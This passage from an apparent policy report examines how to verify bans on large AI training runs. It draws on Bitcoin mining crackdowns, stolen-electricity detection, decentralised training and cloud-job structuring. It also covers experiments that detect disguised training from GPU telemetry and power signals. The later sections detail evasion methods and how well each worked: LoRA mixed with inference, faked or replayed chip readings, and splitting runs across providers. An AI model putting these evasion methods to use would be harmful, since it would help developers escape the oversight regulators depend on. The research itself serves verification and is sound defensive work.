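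| Period | China's estimated share of Bitcoin mining | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75% | TechSpot |
| July–August 2021, just after the ban | About zero | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | Hashrate Index |
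| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | Philpot |

The reported figure of zero was almost certainly wrong. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubted that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites within a month. It thought that many had probably never stopped, and had hidden their location from the pools while the crackdown was at its height. The same data put 3.06% of the world's mining in Germany and 1.97% in Ireland, although the centre knew of no significant mining in either country. The centre also said that the pools covered only about a third of the network. This is a concern for treaty monitoring, because the ban looked like a complete success during the two months when miners had the strongest reason to hide.

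Recent estimates of China's share still differ. In November 2025 Channels TV reported that the analytics firm CryptoQuant put it at 15–20%. Luxor's figure was lower, but TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) noted that it had risen slightly from the previous quarter despite rumours of police raids in Xinjiang. Philpot attributes the decline since then to enforcement there.

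The numbers partly support him. Between the last two rows of the table, China's estimated hash rate fell by about 21%, from 145 to 115 exahashes per second (an exahash is 10¹⁸ guesses), while the whole network's fell by about 9%. But 115 is nearly three times the rate of about 40 that the Cambridge figures imply for January 2022. Newer machines make more guesses for the same electricity, so the number of machines has probably grown less than the hash rate.

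China's share of bitcoin mining is now about a sixth of its 2019 level, although *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that it was falling sharply before the crackdown. By the end of August 2021 the United States had the largest share, followed by Kazakhstan and Russia, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). The decline in China might satisfy a government that mainly wanted to save electricity. A ban on training dangerous models would have to do much better, since one surviving project could be enough to cause the harm.

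The estimates also can't separate miners the police failed to find from miners local officials left alone. In Venezuela, for example, the government reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026, yet the country's estimated hash rate rose by about 20% between March and June. Philpot cites an analyst who says the state runs the overwhelming majority of Venezuelan mining and the ban is aimed at private miners using the residential grid. An outside verifier could not rely on police raids as evidence of compliance in such a country.

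### Finding miners by their electricity

Malaysia finds illegal miners by looking for stolen electricity. Between 2020 and August 2025, the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, caught 13,827 premises stealing power for mining, according to figures given to Parliament and reported in Yunus and Yusof's *Billions lost to Bitcoin farms*. By the same figures, the thefts cost RM4.57 billion (about $1.1 billion), or roughly $80,000 per site. In one operation, described in the Energy Commission's *ST Seizes Bitcoin Machines Worth Over RM2 Million in An OPS RENJAT* (2022), officers seized 349 machines from five vacant premises around the town of Kajang, where illegal connections had cost the utility more than RM1.3 million.

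Most of the search methods are simple. The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025) reports that the utility monitors smart meters and keeps a database of suspects. Ngo's *Malaysia cracks down on illegal Bitcoin miners after $1B in stolen electricity* (2025) describes drones that look for unusual heat and handheld sensors that detect abnormal power use. Some investigations begin when neighbours complain about bird sounds, which turn out to be recordings meant to cover the noise of the machines. DW reported that police, energy regulators and anti-corruption officials have carried out raids together.

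These methods can find a suspicious building, but officers learn what the machines are for only when they go inside. Checks for electricity theft would not flag a miner who paid for all their electricity, however much computing they did.

The Malaysian figures don't give a detection rate, because they count only the sites that the authorities found. They are also hard to reconcile with each other. The Vibes' *Bitcoin power theft costs Malaysia RM4.8 billion says deputy minister* (2025) gives 2,399 cases for 2023 and 2024 together, a yearly rate about half of what the larger count implies. Earlier years may have had more cases, or one "case" may cover several premises, as the Kajang operation did.

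The losses give a rough idea of how much power can be stolen. At a plausible tariff of half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, RM4.57 billion would pay for about 9 billion kilowatt-hours, or an average of about 180 megawatts over the whole period. The chips in a training run of 10²⁶ operations would draw about 27 megawatts by the earlier estimate. A national utility therefore lost several times that much power for more than five years, although the thieves took it in small amounts at thousands of addresses.

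In Iran, war reduced mining far more abruptly than enforcement did in China. Philpot reports that the country's hash rate fell from roughly 9 exahashes per second to 2 after American and Israeli strikes on military and energy infrastructure in February 2026. Iran had been using subsidised electricity to mine Bitcoin to get round sanctions. Philpot says it had less than about 1% of the world's mining even at its peak, but the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance had put its share at 3.11% in August 2021, so the size of the industry before the strikes is uncertain.

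### How far the precedent applies to AI training

Large training runs also use a lot of power and turn nearly all of it into heat. If each of the 349 Kajang machines drew up to 3 kilowatts, together they drew at most about 1 megawatt, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need at least 25 times as much. A site of that size should be much easier to find than a mine in an empty shop. Utility records would still be incomplete, because the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance lists off-grid electricity among the main ways Chinese miners escaped notice.

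AI operators also have less freedom than miners to adjust their power use. Ethan Vera, Luxor's chief operating officer, told Philpot that mines can switch off instantly when electricity is short, but that the AI capacity replacing them can't yet.

Publicly listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing, and are converting their sites. Miners in China have taken advantage of a boom in data centres, according to Channels TV. A large power bill or a warm roof is therefore weak evidence of what is running inside a building, and a verifier would need much more detailed readings to tell AI training from inference.

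Identifying the hardware is less useful for detecting prohibited AI workloads than for detecting Bitcoin mining. A Bitcoin machine can only mine, so an inspector who finds one doesn't need a classifier to identify its workload. The same AI chips can be used both to train models and to serve users. Because these chips are specialised, a verifier can count them more easily by tracking sales from a few manufacturers, but the count doesn't show how owners use them.

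Mining is also unusually easy to divide. A machine needs only a short description of the current puzzle and occasionally sends back an answer, so it can work over a slow connection, far from other machines. Even one graphics card could make a profit in 2021. Chips that train a model together have to pool their gradients for every update, so they are normally kept close together on a fast network. Spreading a training run over many sites creates difficulties that miners, including those who use hijacked machines, do not face. Malaysia's thousands of small mines are therefore a misleading guide to what an illegal frontier training run would look like, at least while such runs need tens of thousands of chips.

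But miners leave one kind of evidence that AI developers don't have to. A miner earns nothing until it submits an answer, and anyone can estimate the total hash rate from how quickly the network finds new answers. Mining pools also have some idea of where their members are, so the Cambridge researchers could notice mining's return to China without visiting any sites. A developer who secretly trains a model doesn't have to send the result to anyone, and there is no public total that a verifier could use to work out how much training is unaccounted for.

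Most miners also stop when they start losing money. Philpot attributes most of the worldwide decline in mining in 2026 to Bitcoin's price, which had fallen by about half, rather than to policy. This gives governments some leverage, because higher costs or slower chips can make a mine unprofitable. But a state that wanted a forbidden model for military reasons might accept the extra cost.

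## Hijacked machines and training split across many sites

A developer who cannot openly train a prohibited model might look for computing power that inspectors would not connect with the project. The developer could hijack other people's machines, as some cryptocurrency miners do, or split the training across many sites that each look too small to matter. How well either method would work depends largely on how much the machines have to communicate.

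### Parasitic computation

In 2001 four researchers at the University of Notre Dame showed that one computer can make strangers' machines do computation for it without breaking into them. They called this parasitic computing, and it relied on checksums, which are numbers that a sender calculates from a message's contents and attaches so that the receiver can detect damage that occurred as the message crossed the internet. Any web server will repeat the calculation for a message from anyone, and discard the message if the results differ.

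The team used it on satisfiability, the same kind of logic problem that Spinellis built into his virus. They sent web servers in North America, Europe and Asia one message for each possible combination of true and false values, which comes to 65,536 messages for a formula with 16 variables. They wrote the messages so that only a correct solution would pass the check. Servers discarded wrong solutions but answered a correct one with a reply that they could not interpret the request, which is how the researchers knew they had found a solution.

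The servers did very little useful work. Each message yielded a few additions and a comparison but took hundreds of processor cycles to send and receive, so the researchers' own desktop computer could have solved the problem with less processing. Even at ten operations per message, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need 10²⁵ messages, or more than a thousand trillion for every person alive.

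The researchers pointed out that a server could not refuse such work without cutting itself off from the internet. Its owner was also unlikely to notice the work, though mainly because it had so little noticeable effect.

### Mining and AI inference on stolen machines

Criminals who want a useful amount of computing from other people's machines have to take control of the machines or of the accounts billed for them. The owner then gets slower computers or a larger bill. Cryptocurrency mining suits hijacked computers because the work is easy to divide among many machines.

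Security researchers have tried to detect covert cryptocurrency mining by its effect on the processor. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), Gangwal and colleagues in 2019 trained standard machine-learning classifiers to recognise mining from performance counters, which are a processor's running totals of events such as completed instructions. They predicted that miners might evade detection by limiting their mining, but that this would reduce their profits.

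The counters are inside the machine, so this kind of detector works best when the owner installs it and wants to know what it finds. Hijacked machines usually send their results to a mining pool, so a cloud provider can also check its network records for connections to pools it knows about.

Criminals now also steal AI inference. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes cases from its Mandiant unit in which intruders ran language models at other companies' expense. One intruder made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, according to *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026). The researchers linked this intruder to a service that sells unlimited use for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate plan.

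Other victims lost more than $100,000 in a single day, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026). These victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and Asia Pacific. Allan Juma of the security company ESET told Tredger that the crime was still niche.

These thefts are expensive enough that the victim can spot them from the bill even if every detector fails. At $100,000 a day, a theft that went unnoticed for 14 days, the median in Mandiant's 2025 cases, would cost $1.4 million. The victim can compare the charges with what its staff did, give investigators its logs and cancel the stolen credentials. A regulator who suspects the operator itself gets no such help, because the operator already knows what the machines are doing and is willing to pay for it.

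Even the largest of these thefts is small compared with frontier training. By the earlier estimate, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 38,000 H100 chips for 90 days, or 82 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the victims' bills would total about $160 million. Stolen access to a finished model is also of little use for training, because the provider decides which program runs and the thief can normally only send requests to the model.

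### Why training needs fast links

The connections between hijacked computers are also poorly suited to training, because the chips in a run have to pool their gradients for every update. Chips traditionally do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Each weight has its own gradient, so training a larger model means sending more data between chips.

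Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean on a home internet connection, which can typically upload about 60 million bits per second. Its example is a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights. If each gradient takes 32 bits and every site has to both send and receive them, one update takes

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

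Training such a model takes about 235,000 updates, so the whole run would last about 5,000 years.

Even the much faster links inside a data centre limit the size of a training run, because using more chips means moving more data every second. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with current technology, runs of up to three months stop being efficient above about 2 × 10²⁸ operations.

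Researchers have made slow links less of an obstacle by reducing the data that sites exchange. *Subspace Networks* (2025) describes a test in which 64 chips trained a model of 8 billion weights, first in one cloud region and then in four across North America, Europe and Asia. Spreading the chips out made training 13 times slower. When the researchers compressed the data the chips exchanged, training across the four regions was as fast as in one.

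### What public runs have achieved

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that people often confuse in policy debates. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites. In decentralised training, many participants contribute machines and no central body is in charge, although no project had fully achieved this when the paper was written.

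Large companies already split training across data centres. OpenAI did so for GPT-4.5, and Google for Gemini 1.5. Google DeepMind (2026) described a system for training across separate "islands" of chips. In tests with Gemma 4 models, the system kept more chips available during hardware failures than conventional training did, and the resulting models scored as well on benchmarks as conventionally trained ones.

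These companies are drawn to splitting training mainly because it is hard to get several gigawatts of electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Splitting a run this way would not hide it, because each site would still draw hundreds of megawatts, far more than the 27 or so that the chips in a run of 10²⁶ operations need.

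Decentralised projects are a better guide to what small, scattered sites can do. The largest so far trained the language model Covenant-72B over ordinary internet connections, and anyone could join (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). At least 70 participants contributed during the run, about 17 at any one time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips.

The table compares it with two earlier internet runs and two models trained in conventional data centres. The operation counts come from the 6*ND* rule, and the scores are from MMLU, a multiple-choice test where random guessing scores about 25%.

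| Model | Where it was trained | Weights | Tokens | Operations | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Psyche Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
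| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B roughly matched the two data-centre models on this test but did slightly worse than both on some others, such as HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models' data and training methods differed, so the scores don't isolate the effect of slow links. Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, so the best decentralised model of early 2026 was about level with a conventional model nearly three years older.

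The participants' chips also spent little time waiting. Each round of Covenant-72B's training took 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, was 82.1%. These percentages don't measure how much the model learned from each operation, which can fall when sites combine their results less often.

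Covenant-72B's participants were recruited through a blockchain, a shared public record that Lidin and colleagues used to count them. The run is good evidence that training over the internet can work at this size, but because it was public, it provides no evidence about whether anyone would notice a secret run.

### How far it could grow

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used about a thousandth of the computing used for the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The computing used in decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

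The next large run, Covenant-72B, fell short of that pace. It was published in March 2026, 15 months after the INTELLECT-1 report, and used about eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1. At 20-fold a year, the increase would have been about 42-fold. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, but they are a reason not to rely on the 20-fold rate.

Epoch AI thinks that slow connections are unlikely to limit the growth of decentralised AI projects soon, and that finding enough chips will be harder. It compares these projects with two existing networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which would total about 2 × 10²⁵ operations over a 100-day training run. Bitcoin miners own roughly $30 billion of equipment, and an AI network worth that much could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. The American threshold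 of 10²⁶ operations lies between these estimates, so whether decentralised projects could cross it depends on which network is the better comparison.

Spreading a run across sites also wastes computing. In experiments Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If that pattern held, a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as many operations as a conventional one to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs probably won't catch up with the frontier this decade. Kryś and colleagues also expect the largest companies to stay ahead, partly because they can adopt any useful method that decentralised projects invent.

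Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, is more pessimistic. He estimates that multi-site runs could pass existing thresholds at a higher cost, but he extrapolates far beyond the scale anyone has tested. He would counter such runs with chip registries and whistleblower programmes.

Open networks may matter to a regulator before they catch up with the frontier. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations each, at most about 200 times Covenant-72B's total. An open network would need training methods as efficient as Anthropic's to get a comparable model from that much computing, but a factor of 200 is still much less reassuring than a factor of 1,000.

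### Runs split between cloud providers

A developer trying to stay under a compute threshold could rent from several cloud companies so that none of them sees a reportable job. Researchers call this compute structuring, after structuring in banking, the practice of splitting a transfer into sums too small to report. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that regulators could detect it.

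Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training. These providers would check customers' identities and keep records, as Heim and colleagues proposed, and would report large jobs to each other or to a central body. Seferis and Fist also assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. If avoiding detection made a run take three years or more, they would count the rule as effective, because the state of the art would have advanced and regulators would have had time to react.

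Under this scheme, each provider first marks every job that could be part of a large training run. The cutoff is 10²⁴ operations, deliberately far below the legal threshold of 10²⁶. Each customer's marked jobs are then added up, whether they ran one after another or ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. An inspector investigates if the total passes the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model in less than three or four years.

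Seferis and Fist argue that a tenant can disguise a job only by adding activity to it. Fake traffic might make training look like something else, but the job would still need the same computing power and the same fast links between machines. This argument is convincing for computing power but weaker for the links, because decentralised training methods are designed to reduce traffic between machines.

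Seferis and Fist reply that even a thousandfold reduction would leave a frontier run exchanging large amounts of data at regular intervals. They accept that their method would fail if the parts of a run could train with almost no communication, in which case signed statements from the hardware might become necessary. They doubt that low-traffic methods would work at the frontier, partly because the experiments they cite stopped at about a billion weights. Covenant-72B, with 72 billion weights, weakens that reason for doubt, but it is not the failure case they describe because its participants still exchanged data every round.

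Kryś and colleagues are less confident. They think providers might detect a split run from the amount of data it exchanges and the addresses it contacts, but that doing so will be difficult unless providers share information. They also expect developers could mask these patterns, and say that work on identity checks and workload monitoring is progressing too slowly.

Seferis and Fist see information sharing as mainly a political problem, since the United States, the EU and China would all have to take part. The totals in their scheme also depend on knowing which jobs belong to the same customer, and Heim and colleagues considered names and payment details the weakest evidence that providers hold. The scheme does not cover developers that own their chips.

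The low first limit would also produce many false alarms. By the earlier figures, about 380 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, and far more companies can rent 380 chips than 38,000. Seferis and Fist accept some unnecessary inspections because few companies can afford frontier training, but that does not limit how many customers would have jobs marked at the first step. They did not test the method, so its detection and false-alarm rates are unknown.

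A size limit alone would flag large inference services as well as training runs. To avoid inspecting every flagged workload, each provider has to recognise training on its own chips, even when a tenant tries to disguise it. Rahman and Tajdari warn that if tenants can hide training from providers, the defence against split runs fails.

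## Experiments in recognising AI training from chip signals

Earlier researchers had shown that chip readings can distinguish machine learning from other computing when nobody is trying to disguise the work. Two studies in 2026 also tested disguised jobs. Rahman and Tajdari used the chip's own readings, while Gargiulo and Kulp, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current in its power cable.

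### The chip's own readings

Nvidia supplies a software library that reports what its chips are doing. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of its values once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic to and from the host computer. Taking these readings doesn't measurably slow the job and gives no access to code, weights or training data.

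The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that were disguised. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 were idle chips or other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The runs lasted under three minutes on average.

For each 30-second window, the detector computes 166 summary numbers, such as the average of a reading, its spread and how regularly it repeats. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote, then classifies the job as machine learning or not. If it is machine learning, a second forest classifies it as training or inference. The second forest uses only patterns over time, not absolute levels of power and memory, so a training job can't pass as inference just by matching its typical levels.

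A simpler test, based only on how much arithmetic a chip does for each byte it fetches from memory, would not have worked. Training does a lot of arithmetic per byte, but 101 of the 286 non-training configurations that Rahman and Tajdari tried fell within the same range. Many of these were language models reading a prompt, which they do by processing all its tokens at once, much as in the forward pass of training.

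The full detector classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It flagged 98.9% of training windows (its detection rate, or recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy. These figures cover nearly all the runs, including the disguised ones, but they describe performance on largely familiar work because the detector could have learned from other runs that used the same disguise. An early version averaged 97.6% on undisguised jobs of a kind missing from its training data.

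The detector also worked well on unfamiliar chips. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight types of GPU and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99.4% accurate. Detectors trained on a single type did worse, and those trained on consumer cards often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. A regulator would therefore need recordings from a range of hardware, which should not be hard to get.

### Five rounds of disguise

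Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they devised new disguises, tested them on the current detector, and retrained it on the results. The last column of the table gives detection rates for a detector retrained on other disguises but not on the one being tested.

| Round | Class of disguise | Detected before retraining | Detected after retraining on other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
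| 1 | Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | Combining earlier methods | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | Dividing the work among chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Disguises by an evader who knew the detector | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Once the detector had examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time, much as antivirus software recognises malware whose signature it already has. Disguises that nobody has seen before are harder for a regulator to detect.

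The detector averaged 95.2% on unseen disguises, or 92.2% when these included disguises made by an evader who knew how it worked. Both averages weight the evasion families equally, but an evader would choose whichever worked best. The detector caught the hardest family only 43% of the time. It caught the next hardest 59% of the time. That family was a simple disguise from the first round that required no knowledge of the detector, so keeping the detector secret would not have been enough.

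In the hardest family, the evader mixed inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adapts an existing model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. LoRA would be a poor way to train a frontier model from scratch, so the 43% is more worrying for a rule against adapting released models to dangerous uses than for a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

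The results for several chips are the most encouraging for enforcing a compute threshold, since no frontier training run fits on one chip. Chips that train together exchange data in recognisable patterns, which gives an evader more to disguise. But the largest test used eight chips in one server. Rahman and Tajdari expect training across many servers to remain distinctive because it needs so much communication. That seems likely, but they did not test it, nor did they test specially written low-level code or chips from other manufacturers.

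Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the contest structurally favours the defender. Their experiment doesn't quite support this, because the defender moved last in every round and nobody attacked the final detector. They want more rounds to find out whether an evader who knows the detector can always beat it.

They also argue that training takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, and that an evader cannot avoid this without giving up the weight updates. But a verifier often won't know how many tokens an operator has processed. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured A100 chips and found that power draw alone places only a weak limit on hidden computation.

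A power meter outside the GPU can still help detect disguised workloads. Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer's power at the wall socket during 49 of their workloads. During ordinary AI and scientific jobs, the parts of the computer other than the GPU drew 68 to 80 watts. Under four of the disguises, which kept the main processor busy, they drew 180 to 230 watts. The GPU's own readings did not include this extra power.

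### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski probe, a loop that senses changes in the current in a wire. They clamped it around the power cable of a single H200 and took five-second recordings at 10 million samples a second. Their 930 recordings of undisguised workloads covered 17 open language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI.

Their detector also used two random forests. It distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on language models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 55% of the time.

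Training was easiest to recognise by its weight update. The chip's arithmetic units are busy during the forward and backward passes. During the update, the chip probably spends more time waiting for memory, so it draws less current, leaving a brief dip that inference lacks. Almost all the signal was at frequencies below 20,000 cycles a second. Accuracy was still about 95% when the researchers kept only one sample in 256, so a verifier may not need equipment as fast as theirs.

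Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, using four methods on each of the 17 models. A detector that had seen the other three disguises caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The exception was again LoRA mixed with inference, which it caught 48 to 88% of the time, a range that reflects differences between the models. (The study gives Rahman and Tajdari's average across evasion families as 98.2%, but that was their accuracy over the whole collection of runs. The average for unseen disguises was 92.2%.)

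Adding a rule that searched for the brief dip in current raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%. The classifier had not been trained on this LoRA disguise, but the researchers knew about it and wrote the rule to catch it, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would handle a new disguise. They set the rule's threshold so that it caused no false alarms on their undisguised recordings, but when they set it using only some of those recordings and tested it on the rest, there were some false alarms.

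Unlike Rahman and Tajdari, they also measured how much the disguises slowed training. Training speed fell by 28 to 69% on the four models for which they give figures. If a run of 10²⁶ operations slowed by the same amount, a developer who wanted to finish in 90 days would need between 53,000 and 124,000 H100s instead of 38,000. That is a large extrapolation from one chip, and the lower figure comes from a disguise that the detector always caught. The disguise that was hardest to detect cut training speed by 34 to 69%.

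Rahman and Tajdari call such disguises economically unviable at frontier scale, which seems too strong. These penalties are far smaller than those of homomorphic encryption, and a rich company or a state could pay one and a half or even three times the normal price for a model it badly wanted.

### The same detectors on new recordings

Both studies tested their detectors on recordings that the same team had made with the same equipment. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took two detectors that Gargiulo and Kulp had published and tried them on his own recordings from an H200. One had been trained on examples of disguised AI training and the other had not.

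The detector trained on disguised workloads caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference. But it also flagged every window in which the chip was only processing prompts, which is permitted. The other detector flagged 2.4% of those windows but missed one of the three runs completely. Kimpson points out that a verifier could not have predicted from the detectors themselves which mistake each would make.

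This was a hard test because Kimpson's equipment took about a fiftieth as many samples per second, and his language model had 168 million weights, far fewer than any model the detectors had learned from. But a regulator would face similar differences, because operators will run models it has never recorded. Rahman and Tajdari's success on new types of chip doesn't settle whether detectors can cope with such differences, because the hardware in their test changed more than the workload did.

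Another gap is that Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings of inference covered only the reading of prompts. A chat service also generates replies one token at a time, which loads a chip differently because it depends more on memory than on arithmetic. Their 97% result therefore does not cover a large part of what an ordinary AI service does.

Neither study includes reinforcement learning in its list of training jobs. Reinforcement learning mixes inference with weight updates, which makes it roughly resemble the disguised training that is hardest to detect. A detector might therefore miss it even when the developer isn't trying to hide it.

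### One prohibited job in a thousand

Suppose a provider runs 1,000 jobs, of which one is prohibited training and the rest are inference or other permitted work. If Rahman and Tajdari's overall rates applied to whole jobs, the base-rate formula that Axelsson used for intrusion alarms would give

P(prohibited | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.989) / (0.001 × 0.989 + 0.999 × 0.0306) ≈ 0.031

The provider would probably catch the one real violation but would also get about 31 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 32 would be correct. In the researchers' tests, 97% of alarms were correct, because slightly more than half of the windows they tested came from training jobs.

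If the prohibited job used the hardest disguise, the provider would have a 43% chance of catching it, and only 1.4% of alarms would be correct on average. For half of all alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, a thirtieth of its measured value. The provider could lower the rate by requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more training.

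The calculation may be too pessimistic, because the measured rates are for 30-second windows and real jobs last much longer. One chip produces 2,880 of these windows a day. If errors were scattered at random, the detector would flag about 3% of a permitted job's windows and 43% or more of a disguised training job's, so an hour of readings would be enough to tell them apart.

Kimpson's results suggest that errors are not scattered like that. The detector that flagged every window of prompt reading would have kept flagging that job however long the provider watched.

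The example is also too optimistic in assuming that none of the permitted jobs is training. Most proposed rules allow small or licensed training runs. If 200 of the 999 permitted jobs were such runs, the detector would correctly flag about 198 of them as training, but each would give the inspector another alarm about lawful work.

The provider could avoid most of these alarms by first filtering customers by size, as Heim and colleagues suggested, and then checking whether the remaining customers had declared a training run. This would leave so few cases that a false-alarm rate of 3.06% is low enough to be useful.

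### When the operator controls the readings

A suspect operator controls the software that collects its chips' readings. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator could invent readings, or replay old readings from a permitted job while running a hidden job.

The inspector would then see the same readings whether or not the chips were training a model. The detection rate would equal the false-alarm rate, and both would cancel out of the base-rate formula:

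P(prohibited | alarm) = P(prohibited)

The absence of an alarm would be just as uninformative. A better classifier would not help, because the readings would contain no information about the hidden job. The readings would be useful only if the verifier could check them independently.

Rahman and Tajdari accept that their results apply to a suspect operator only if special hardware prevents it from altering the readings. Kimpson and colleagues write that the necessary protections do not yet exist. For now, the high detection rates are evidence only about tenants on an honest provider's machines.

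An external probe avoids the problem because the verifier owns it, but somebody has to install it in the operator's building, protect it and probably stay to watch it. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson each measured a single chip, and a run of 10²⁶ operations uses tens of thousands of them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested, in simulation, a power meter for a whole site, which would take far fewer instruments.

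Another approach is to give the chip some work and time its answer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) presents tests for a verifier who trusts neither the chip nor its host computer. The verifier sends a problem that includes fresh random numbers, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. A correct answer that arrives late suggests that the chip was busy with something else.

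The experiments used four kinds of problem, including a puzzle like those in cryptocurrency mining, which occupies both processor and memory. Another was a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors can't speed it up. A third was the multiplication of large matrices, which uses the circuits that do most of a language model's arithmetic.

The fourth tests whether the chip's memory is free. The verifier fills part of it with random data, then asks at an unpredictable moment for a calculation that depends on that data. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer to make room for a model, the chip takes longer to fetch it. With 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, the delay was more than a third of a second, which is easy to measure even over a network.

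Monfared and colleagues ran the tests on T4 and H100 chips that were also running language models. The mining puzzle took longer when the chip was running a model with 7 billion weights than when it was running one with 1.1 billion. A model with 72 billion weights left too little memory on an H100 for the verifier's data, and the memory test showed the expected delay.

The first three tests have to run continuously, so they use power and slow down permitted work. The memory test uses little power and barely slows that work, but it takes up most of an H100's memory. Few companies would accept that on chips they use to serve customers.

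The delays also give little information about what a chip is doing. All the competing jobs in these experiments were inference, so the results don't show whether the tests could distinguish inference from training. Monfared and colleagues give no false-alarm or miss rates. Their method seems better suited to checking that chips are idle, as a treaty might require during a pause, than to policing chips that are allowed to run some workloads but not others.

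### Permitted and forbidden inference

A government might prohibit some uses of finished models, including running models above a certain size, running models it has not approved, and using approved models for purposes such as designing weapons. There is much less evidence about detecting these uses than about detecting training.

The closest experiment tested WAVE, a system that uses a chip's performance counters to check what kind of model is running. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it distinguished families of inference workloads with 87 to 93% accuracy. Collecting the counters added 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. An inspector could use such a tool for an occasional spot check but not for continuous monitoring.

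The developers' published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, checks claims about a model's size. It tests whether a model is at least as large as a cloud service says, which would help a customer who suspected that the service had substituted a cheaper model. It also tests whether a model exceeds a claimed maximum, which is closer to what a regulator would want. The developers included disguised models in the second test, but the data cover only 14 configurations. The false claims in both tests were wrong by 25%, so the results do not show whether WAVE would detect a smaller violation.

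A limit on model size is probably the easiest rule on inference to check, because a larger model needs more memory and arithmetic. Observers may also be able to identify a model's architecture. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments that did this using a GPU's magnetic field or its memory traffic. But two models can have the same architecture and different weights. An approved model and a copy retrained to help with weapons would perform almost the same operations, and no study described here tried to tell such a pair apart.

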